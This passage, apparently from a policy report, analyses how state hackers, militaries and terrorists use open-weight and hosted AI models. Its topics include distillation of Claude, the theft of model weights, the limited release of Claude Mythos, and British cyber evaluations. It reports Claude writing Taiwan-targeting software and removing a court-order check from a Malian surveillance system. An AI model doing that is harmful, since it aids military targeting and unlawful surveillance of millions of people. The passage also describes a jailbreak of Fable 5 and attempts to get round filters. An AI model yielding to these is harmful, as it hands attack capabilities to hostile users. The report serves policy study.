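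The most likely benefit was secrecy. The developer of a hosted model would have had a record of the group's questions, and renting servers to run a model would have cost money and left a billing trail. A model inside the victim's network could also sort stolen files there, so the hackers would only have to send out the interesting ones, though nobody has reported that UNC6508 did this.

Running the model on hijacked machines exposed the group to a different observer, the victim, who pays for the computing and can see it in the bill. Ticong advises research organisations to trace any sudden use of powerful processors to an approved project, but notes that these organisations already use so much computing that they may overlook an intruder's share.

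### Two projects that Claude helped to build

In two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, users combined Claude with a model they ran themselves. Anthropic does not name either model or describe it as open-weight. Mali's intelligence service is very unlikely to have trained its own model, so it probably used a downloaded one. The Chinese project could have used a downloaded model or an unreleased one from a Chinese developer.

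In the Chinese case, a defence researcher used Claude to write roughly 16 linked programs for electronic warfare and for suppressing an opponent's air defences. The suite modelled radars, missile sites and command posts, estimated how well jamming would work, and ranked which targets to suppress first. The researcher made 12 versions. Partway through, Anthropic saw the default scenario change to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and batteries of Patriot missiles. The researcher also ran a model on an internal network and connected the suite to it.

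Anthropic linked this user to several Chinese research institutions, including the academy behind ChatBIT. By 2026, researchers there could choose from many open models far better than the first Llama. This user still made the effort to reach an American hosted model that is not available in China, despite the risk that Anthropic would notice. This suggests Claude was noticeably better at writing the software than any model the researcher could run privately. The local model had the advantage that it could work with material that must not leave the internal network.

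In the Malian project, the division of work between Claude and a local model was clearer. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to design and write Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flags users of encryption, and infers secret meetings. The local model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove that check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

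An intelligence officer could write a dossier without a language model, but no service has enough officers to write one on request for any of 25 million numbers. The local model let the service work at that scale. The service could instead have hired analysts, bought a system from a commercial surveillance company, or sent intercepted calls to a hosted model abroad, where the developer might read them. Running an open-weight model locally was cheap and kept the calls private.

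### What a developer gives up

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Llama 13B | Presumably the researchers' own machines | Nobody outside China |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hugging Face's service | Hugging Face, or the owner of a stolen token |
| UNC6508 (suspected) | Unnamed open-weight model | Victims' cloud accounts | The victim or its cloud provider |
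| Air-defence targeting suite | Unnamed local model, plus Claude | Internal network | Anthropic, for Claude only |
| Lakana 360 | Unnamed local model, plus Claude | Intelligence service's premises | Anthropic, for Claude only |

In all five cases, the developer of the downloaded model could neither watch the user nor close an account to stop them. Meta learned what the PLA's researchers had done with Llama from their publications, which showed only what they chose to print. Researchers from the same academy were much more visible when they used a hosted model, because Anthropic could follow the targeting suite through its versions and see when the targets became Taiwanese.

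If Meta had decided in November 2024 that the first Llama was dangerous, it could have removed the files from its website, but the copies in Beijing would still have worked. By contrast, a company that hosts its model can withdraw it or add a filter that applies to every user from the next day.

Still, these powers help only to the extent that the developer uses them. Anthropic banned the Chinese researcher after 12 versions of the targeting suite, and the Malian consultant after the system was in use. Both users kept the software that Claude had written, and Anthropic could not take it back, just as a developer cannot take back downloaded weights. A fair comparison is therefore between open release and the partial, often late control that developers of hosted models have in practice.

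### The American argument over open weights

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden recognised both the benefits of AI and the risk that people would remove models' safeguards, and asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. In a July 2024 report, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, because the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified.

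The NTIA reached this view by weighing the benefits of open weights against their marginal risk, the measure that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. Open models let small companies and universities work with AI that they could not afford to build, let outside researchers study how the models work, and let users keep their data on their own machines. The agency still wanted the government to keep collecting evidence, test new models against it, and be ready to act if the risks grew, including by limiting access.

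Critics can object that if the government waits for evidence of harm before it restricts a model, the weights will already be public and a restriction can no longer remove them. The evidence may also come late because nobody can monitor how people use downloaded models. The ChatBIT research was already in print when the NTIA published its report, but Reuters did not cover it until three months later.

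ChatBIT would probably not have changed the agency's conclusion, because its results were modest and the PLA had other models to choose from. But it does show that a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred. Based on the case, Cheung asks for stronger oversight of how people use open models, but not for an end to their release. William Hannas of Georgetown University doubted that anyone could keep China out of "the cookie jar", because Chinese and American AI researchers work together so closely.

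The main practical objection to an American restriction is that it would bind only American developers. APT28 chose Qwen, a Chinese model, which would have remained available whatever the Commerce Department did to Meta. A restriction would do more if the best open models were American, or if China imposed one too. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) extends the objection to hosted models. Uren interprets a June 2026 warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that the agencies no longer believe powerful hacking abilities can be limited to well-meaning users. However, open models still trail the best hosted ones, and delaying attackers' access can help defenders.

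Export law may offer a middle course. Meyer (2024) cites encryption as a precedent. US rules can restrict the export of open-source encryption software unless its authors publish it with no limits on redistribution. Meyer expected it to be harder to convince the US government that a truly open standard for AI served its security interests. But when the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

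That July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further than the NTIA and encouraged American companies to release open models as a way to spread American technology and values. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) endorsed the plan and described wide adoption of models like Llama as essential to American leadership.

By the summer of 2026 the public argument was mostly about competition with China. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had urged Washington to support American open models against those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, which were approaching the best American models. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg also argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI.

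Meta dismissed the PLA's use of Llama as irrelevant partly because Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. But that argument holds only while the Chinese models are about as good, and Meta now wants American open models to beat them. Releasing Muse Spark 1.2 adds almost nothing to what the PLA can do if the model is no better than what Chinese laboratories already give away. If it is clearly better, the PLA's researchers get a better model as soon as Meta publishes the weights, and they benefit from the release until a Chinese model catches up.

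## Whether these groups could train or copy a comparable model

Withholding a model delays adversaries only until they build, copy or download one that is as good. Two students matched GPT-2 in six months, but the far larger GPT-3 is a better guide to what governments and large companies can do.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, which OpenAI did not publish. Lambda, a company that rents out processors, soon estimated that the computing for one training run would cost about $4.6 million.

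A Chinese team from Huawei and several research institutions presented PanGu-α in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3. Its largest version had 200 billion weights, and the team trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips, so the project did not depend on American processors. But this version was trained on far less text than GPT-3, so it may not have been as capable even though it matched GPT-3 in size.

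Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to reproduce GPT-3, in May 2022, almost two years after the original. Meta trained it on 992 Nvidia chips in about two months. The paper lists 19 authors, compared with 31 for GPT-3, and reports that hardware failures forced staff to restart the training by hand at least 35 times. OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on many tests and worse on some. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied for them. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research project using a French public supercomputer, released BLOOM, a model of the same size that anyone could download.

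In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that deploying a system like GPT-3 was well within the capacity of foreign governments, especially those of China and Russia. They thought finding the computing power to train and run one would be harder, but almost certainly possible.

The CSET judgement mostly proved correct. China already had PanGu-α, and in June 2022 the Russian company Yandex published YaLM 100B, which it had trained for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. It was a little over half the size of GPT-3 and came out two years later. However, technology companies built both models. No hacking group or intelligence service is known to have trained such a model for itself, so the judgement is better evidence about countries than about the groups that work for them.

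Ben Cottier, in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), studied how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to others. He concluded that the main obstacle had been access to computing power, followed by machine-learning and engineering expertise. A rich organisation could overcome both without knowing any secrets held only by OpenAI, but most organisations had to wait for a rich one to publish a model's weights.

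### What a leading model costs now

Training has since become far more expensive. In a 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. They projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, the final training run for a leading 2026 model would cost more than $400 million, excluding failed experiments and most salaries. Developers rarely publish their actual costs, which may be higher.

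Chips are harder for these groups to get than money. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and leading developers have since built clusters of 100,000 or more. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 of these chips would cost $3 billion, not including buildings or electricity. An American company can rent them for a few months, but a government under sanctions would have to buy or smuggle them, and a purchase of that size is hard to hide.

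Matching an older model is much cheaper than matching the newest one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips and estimated the rental cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. V3 competed with models that had cost several times as much. A government might therefore be able to build a model comparable to last year's best but not to today's.

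### Four governments with different options

Of the four countries usually named in these cases, only China has laboratories within months of the American leaders. It makes its own AI chips, although American export controls limit its access to the best chips, and its law requires companies to assist intelligence agencies on request. If an American developer withheld a model, China's government would at most have to wait for its own companies to catch up.

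Russia has companies that can train language models, but it also relies on foreign models. The Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, Anthropic found that DeepSeek was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, an IT worker handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, had chosen a Chinese model for the work. His requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to Anthropic, an American company.

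Iran and North Korea have no AI developer close to the leading ones, and their hackers still relied on Google's Gemini in late 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Iranian group APT42 used it to debug code, build malicious tools and study ways to exploit software flaws. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, used it to profile staff at security and defence companies.

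North Korea has the money to train a comparable model. The FBI held its hackers responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which would have paid for more than one leading training run. But North Korea could not easily use stolen cryptocurrency to buy 100,000 restricted processors and hire the engineers to run them.

*From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, by the security company TrendAI, looks for the reasons behind these differences. It starts from the conditions in each of the same four countries and examines what shapes the adoption of AI by state-aligned hackers there. A country's AI industry can't fully explain the differences. If hackers simply used the best model made at home, Chinese groups would have little reason to risk opening accounts with American companies.

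### Why Chinese groups still use American models

The obvious reason to use Claude when a local model is available is quality. That seems to be why the Chinese researcher who wrote air-defence targeting software used both. Some Chinese developers have also chosen Claude for their customers. Anthropic found that, in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude from people who believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model.

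One of Moonshot's customers was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. He wanted help analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to tell whether one person was behaving abnormally. He had chosen a Chinese model but unknowingly got an American one. His case weakens the idea that Chinese military users always prefer Claude, but suggests that the Chinese alternative was sometimes less independent of American models than it looked.

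Resellers also make Claude easy to reach from China, and a group that mixes several models loses little when one company bans it.

Finally, public reports exaggerate the preference, because American companies publish accounts of misuse and Chinese companies generally don't. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that hackers are turning to Chinese models because they are cheap, have weaker safeguards and come from developers that don't report abuse. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to research targets and write malware. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

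TeamT5 counted attacks, not successful break-ins, and other things may have changed at the same time. But if its account is right, these groups already had a usable alternative to Claude and Gemini in the summer of 2026. However, DeepSeek forwarded some requests sent through coding tools like those hackers use to run agents, so a group that used its hosted service this way in July 2026 may sometimes have been using Claude. This does not apply to groups that had downloaded the weights.

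In another attack that Lee describes, agents spent four days in early July mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream analysed the attack but could not identify the model the agents used. A developer estimating the marginal effect of its own release needs to know which model was used more than how many records were stolen.

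A group may also use conventional software instead of a model. From 2018 until June 2026, a Chinese contractor whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army ran QScan, a system that scanned the internet for weak points from many computers at once. Human engineers built it years before hackers had agents to do such work. A group with a system like that would gain less from an agent that scans networks than a group starting from nothing would.

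### Terrorists and criminals as borrowers

Terrorist groups are unlikely to train a leading model. CSIS argues that such groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment can cost them money, expose their members or kill someone. They also have methods that already work, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Few of their members are scientists or engineers, and testing a new system would give intelligence agencies more chances to notice it.

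When such groups adopt technology, they usually use tools built by others, as Islamic State did with social media and encrypted messaging. In India, investigators accused a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch of a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. According to their charge sheet, he had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. Without ChatGPT, he would have turned to another chatbot or more videos rather than train a model.

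A group that wants a model without safeguards doesn't need to build one from scratch, because it can start with a free one. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the platform Hugging Face on 26 May 2026 and thought that even a mediocre programmer could turn one into an extremist chatbot. Most of those models are variants of others or far too weak to help with anything difficult, so the count is a poor measure of their ability.

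Some criminals pretend to have trained their own model when they are using someone else's. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined Xanthorox, a service advertised on criminal forums as an independent model, and found that it ran on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. If people who sell hacking tools for a living find it easier to disguise someone else's model than to train their own, an armed group with less technical skill is unlikely to train one.

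### Three British forecasts

Britain's NCSC has published three forecasts of who would gain from AI in hacking. The earliest, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), covered the following two years. It rated the expected gain on a scale of minimal, moderate, "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers |
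|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected unskilled hackers to gain most from better phishing. It expected the strongest states to be best placed to use AI for advanced malware, because a model could produce malware that evaded current filters only if it had learned from high-quality examples, and there was a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough of them. For simple tasks such as phishing, publicly available models had already largely removed the need for hackers to build their own models.

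The forecast for phishing fits what OpenAI, Microsoft and Google found in 2024. The forecast for moving through a network was too low. In September 2025, still within the two years, AI agents used by GTG-1002, the Chinese state group, were doing much of this work. Later evidence also weakens the argument about data. The Russian group GTG-20006 used Claude, a general commercial model, to rebuild its malware so that it would escape detection. Nobody has reported that the group first trained a model on a secret archive of malware.

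The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged that in the near term "only highly capable state actors" with enough money, data and expertise would harness AI's full potential in advanced operations, and that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported the NCSC as saying that only such states would have the resources to build their own offensive models, which is a stronger claim than the NCSC made. The NCSC also expected the release of capable open models to make it easier to build similar models and narrower tools, so its assessment does not rule out a criminal group having a modest model of its own.

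In a 2026 commentary on the Five Eyes agencies' warning about AI, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also expected the most advanced operations to remain concentrated among states that could adapt models or build dedicated systems.

Half of this judgement has held up well. The known attackers of 2026 from outside the leading states used models that other people had trained, but this was less of a handicap than the NCSC had assumed. The Russian-speaking hackers behind exploit_agent, for example, relied partly on commercial models for a system that could attack without an operator.

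The NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. British intelligence analysts use that word for a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so one such attack would not prove the estimate wrong. It is also debatable whether exploit_agent counts as advanced, since it attacked flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. AI models are more clearly getting better at hacking. By 1 December 2026, two had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which nobody had planted a flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

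The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November, covers the same period. In the review, the agency considers it "highly likely" (a probability of 80% or more) that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It considers an AI-assisted ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure equally probable.

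Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said China was "best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure and highly likely to intend to do so, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In June he had said he expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). Attackers can do that with a downloaded model, and Russia would not need a leading AI laboratory of its own to do it routinely.

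China rejects the accusation. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who called the British claims grandstanding and accused Western countries of leading the militarisation of AI. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations. If that report is correct, American state hackers don't need to copy a leading model, though this doesn't rebut the British charge.

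### Copying by distillation

A company can avoid much of the work of developing a model by distilling someone else's. To do this, engineers send a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a weaker "student" model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Distillation is most useful when the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the steps it writes before the final answer, because the student can then learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

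Anthropic reported in September 2026 that seven Chinese companies had distilled Claude without permission. It gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
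| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks, so its daily average, calculated from Anthropic's totals, is more than three times Moonshot's. The totals also cover different uses. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot passed many of Claude's answers straight to paying customers.

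Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 false accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, worded to make Claude write out its reasoning. Alibaba used the responses to help train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of Qwen, and also used Claude in its own research on model design. When Anthropic closed one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

The other two companies obtained Claude's answers indirectly. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data sellers, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models. Anthropic believes this let MiniMax collect the shell company's customers' conversations.

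Google had seen the same practice on a smaller scale. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign whose operators used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google noticed in real time and limited what they could obtain. The companies and researchers behind such attempts came from all over the world.

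On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, but their defence does not cover the false accounts and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes, or the forwarding of customers' private data.

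How much the copying helped is harder to establish. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that one unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, found in its own experiments that distillation could bring large gains with fewer exchanges than they had collected, but it has not shown how much worse Qwen or Kimi would have been without Claude.

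Distillation still requires engineers, chips and a reasonably good student model. It also requires an existing teacher model, so a company that relied on it entirely would always be behind. Anthropic has tried to widen the gap by showing users only a summary of Claude's reasoning and by asking suspicious customers to verify their identity. Stronger safeguards can also deter copying. When Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, the filters spoiled the results, and its staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

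Distillation affects hackers and terrorists mainly through copied models that others release. An Iranian intelligence service could try to distil Claude, but it would get a better result with less effort by downloading a model from a Chinese company that had already done so. Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's conversations can pick up dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when those conversations contain little about either subject, and that it does not inherit the original model's safeguards. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can get some of the capabilities that Anthropic had tried to restrict to account holders.

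### Stealing the weights

A thief who obtained a model's weights would have an exact copy, without paying for training or waiting for a model trained to imitate the original to catch up. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND ranked possible thieves in five classes by the resources they could put into one operation, and identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer.

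| RAND's class | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

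Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reliably withstand the most demanding kind of attack, and that protecting against one would take years of work and government help. By this ranking, a terrorist group has little chance of stealing a leading model unless it recruits an employee. The most capable states have a good chance if they are willing to spend as much on it as they would on a major weapons secret.

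Stealing a model would suit a country with excellent hackers and few chips. Training takes tens of thousands of chips, but a single copy of a finished model can run on a few dozen at most. North Korea and Russia therefore have more to gain than China from stealing a model rather than building one. A stolen copy would also keep working if the country that stole it lost access to Chinese models, though it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

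The best-known losses of model weights, such as the leak of the first Llama, did not involve state hackers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. That year American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies, but the files concerned Google's chips and data-centre software. A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 did not reach the systems that held its models.

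Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracked. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful theft would leave few traces and the developer would still have its own copy. States may have had little reason to steal a model they could rent for a few dollars, or when they could download one nearly as good. If a developer withholds its best model, states can no longer rent it, which makes stealing it more attractive.

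### How much delay counts

The argument that China could build a comparable model itself is fair if a delay of several months makes no difference, which depends on the task. Chinese propagandists already have models that write good Spanish, so getting a better one six months late would make almost no difference to them. A delay could matter more in hunting for software flaws. In 2025 the NCSC put the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks on it at days, so a six-month head start could help defenders a great deal.

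The argument that they could train a leading model themselves is much weaker for Russia, and wrong for Iran, North Korea and every known terrorist group. They can still get a good model soon after a Chinese company publishes its weights. How long they wait depends on Chinese laboratories' progress and willingness to publish, and hardly at all on their own engineers. If those laboratories stopped publishing, China's own position would barely change, but Iran's hackers would have only older models, whatever they could steal, and accounts that an American company can close.

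## Withholding Claude Mythos in 2026 and the lead it gave

In 2019 OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 while it held back the full one. Anthropic tried a different way of keeping Claude Mythos Preview from dangerous users. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to offer it to the public, and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. These organisations used a hosted model, so Anthropic kept the weights.

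Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model also wrote working attacks on many of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic pointed to earlier state-sponsored attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, whereas OpenAI had named no government that wanted GPT-2.

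### Who got access

At launch, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It chose them because they could fix the flaws they found in widely used software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

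Anthropic did not expect to keep this ability from attackers permanently. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the time before then, and it added about 150 organisations to the project. They were spread across more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water and healthcare. The roughly 200 organisations with access were still a very small share of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers that Anthropic estimated would probably need such tools.

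### What the British tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April using puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in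 May a newer version finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

Nobody defended these simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about 3 months ahead. The gap of roughly four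 months between the models is a better guide than the 7-month figure to what an attacker gained from Mythos in particular, though the two models' ranges overlap.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Organisations found far more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on looking. When the developers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's practical advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saves defenders time.

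### From a closed preview to a filtered public model

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Both used the same underlying model, which was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable had filters against hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

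Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an attack. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

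Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview during the suspension, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. The restriction was meant for hostile states, but it cut off an allied agency that works on cyber defense.

Anthropic then widened access again. In August it added Mythos 5 to its software-scanning product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it set up three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work.

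Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have been the current pair since 9 November, and they again share one underlying model. When Fable's filters flag a question about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Security teams can apply for Mythos, which blocks less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that by default the company keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days to check for misuse.

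Anthropic has moved from restricting a model to restricting one of its abilities. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5.2 in 76.3%. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, reached 67.6% when Anthropic tested it without safeguards. If the test stayed equally hard, ordinary customers now use a model with more than twice the score of the one Anthropic withheld in April. Anthropic relies on filters and account checks to keep spies from using that ability, so a new jailbreak could matter more now than in April, when spies had no account to try it on.

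### The users who guessed an address

A few people reportedly got into Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an anonymous source, described a handful of users in a private online forum who had been using the model regularly for two weeks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they had guessed the model's web address, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them had links to an outside company that worked for Anthropic.

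Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own core systems were affected, but it did not confirm the report. The users were apparently not hacking with the model (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026), and nobody has tied them to a state. But if hobbyists could get in by guessing, an intelligence service might have done so too and drawn less attention. The users reached only the hosted model, so Anthropic could cut them off.

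### How far behind the open models were

The value of withholding Mythos depends partly on how soon attackers can download a model that is as good. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. It measured the gap as the time between their release dates.

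AISI first tested the models on 70 tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI then ran "The Last Ones" ten times with each model, to see how far it could get through a long attack by itself.

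| Open model | Its equal on the narrow tasks | Its equal on the simulated attack | Cost of one simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

The better open model was therefore 4 to 7 months behind. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

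The open models were also cheaper. A run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a group running its own copy of an open model would pay for computers instead. Safeguards did little to stop AISI, which overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

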